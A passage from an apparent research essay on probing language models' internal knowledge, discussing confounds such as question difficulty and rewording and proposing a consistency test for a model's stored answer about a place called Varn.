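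This explanation does not fit Gekhman and colleagues' results as well. A general bias towards yes does not affect *K*, which depends only on how the answers are ranked. Gekhman and colleagues had also already compared their probe with the model's true-or-false judgements, and their questions required recalling facts rather than checking logic. Still, the smaller gap for Llama shows how much the result depends on the model, and a better output-based score could narrow the gap further.

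A probe may also detect how hard a question is instead of what the model knows. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes features of the question that any model could detect, such as the topic, from signals specific to one model, such as whether it has retrieved the fact. It trains probes on one model's activations to predict whether another model will answer correctly. If these probes work as well as probes trained on the second model's own activations, they probably rely on features of the question. Comparing several answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, largely removes this problem.

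Rewording is harder to deal with. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes and true-or-false judgements on statements reworded without changing their meaning, and concludes that both depend on the statements' superficial resemblance to the models' training text. The probes that Dies and colleagues used to measure belief stability could have the same weakness. An internal readout can therefore vary with the wording even if the underlying memory does not.

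Researchers could look for the memory answer about Varn with a probe trained on other questions that the model answers the same way under every wording, including those it answers falsely. They could then apply Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard and check whether the probe ranked the same city first under all ten wordings. The result would be more convincing if it also predicted the model's behaviour. Calderon and colleagues expect a model to give a stored fact consistently when it reasons, whereas trying more answers without reasoning should produce the right one only occasionally. If the probe ranked Linz first under every wording, and the model consistently answered Linz after reasoning, Linz would be a better candidate for the memory answer than Graz, even though the model initially answered Graz six times out of ten.
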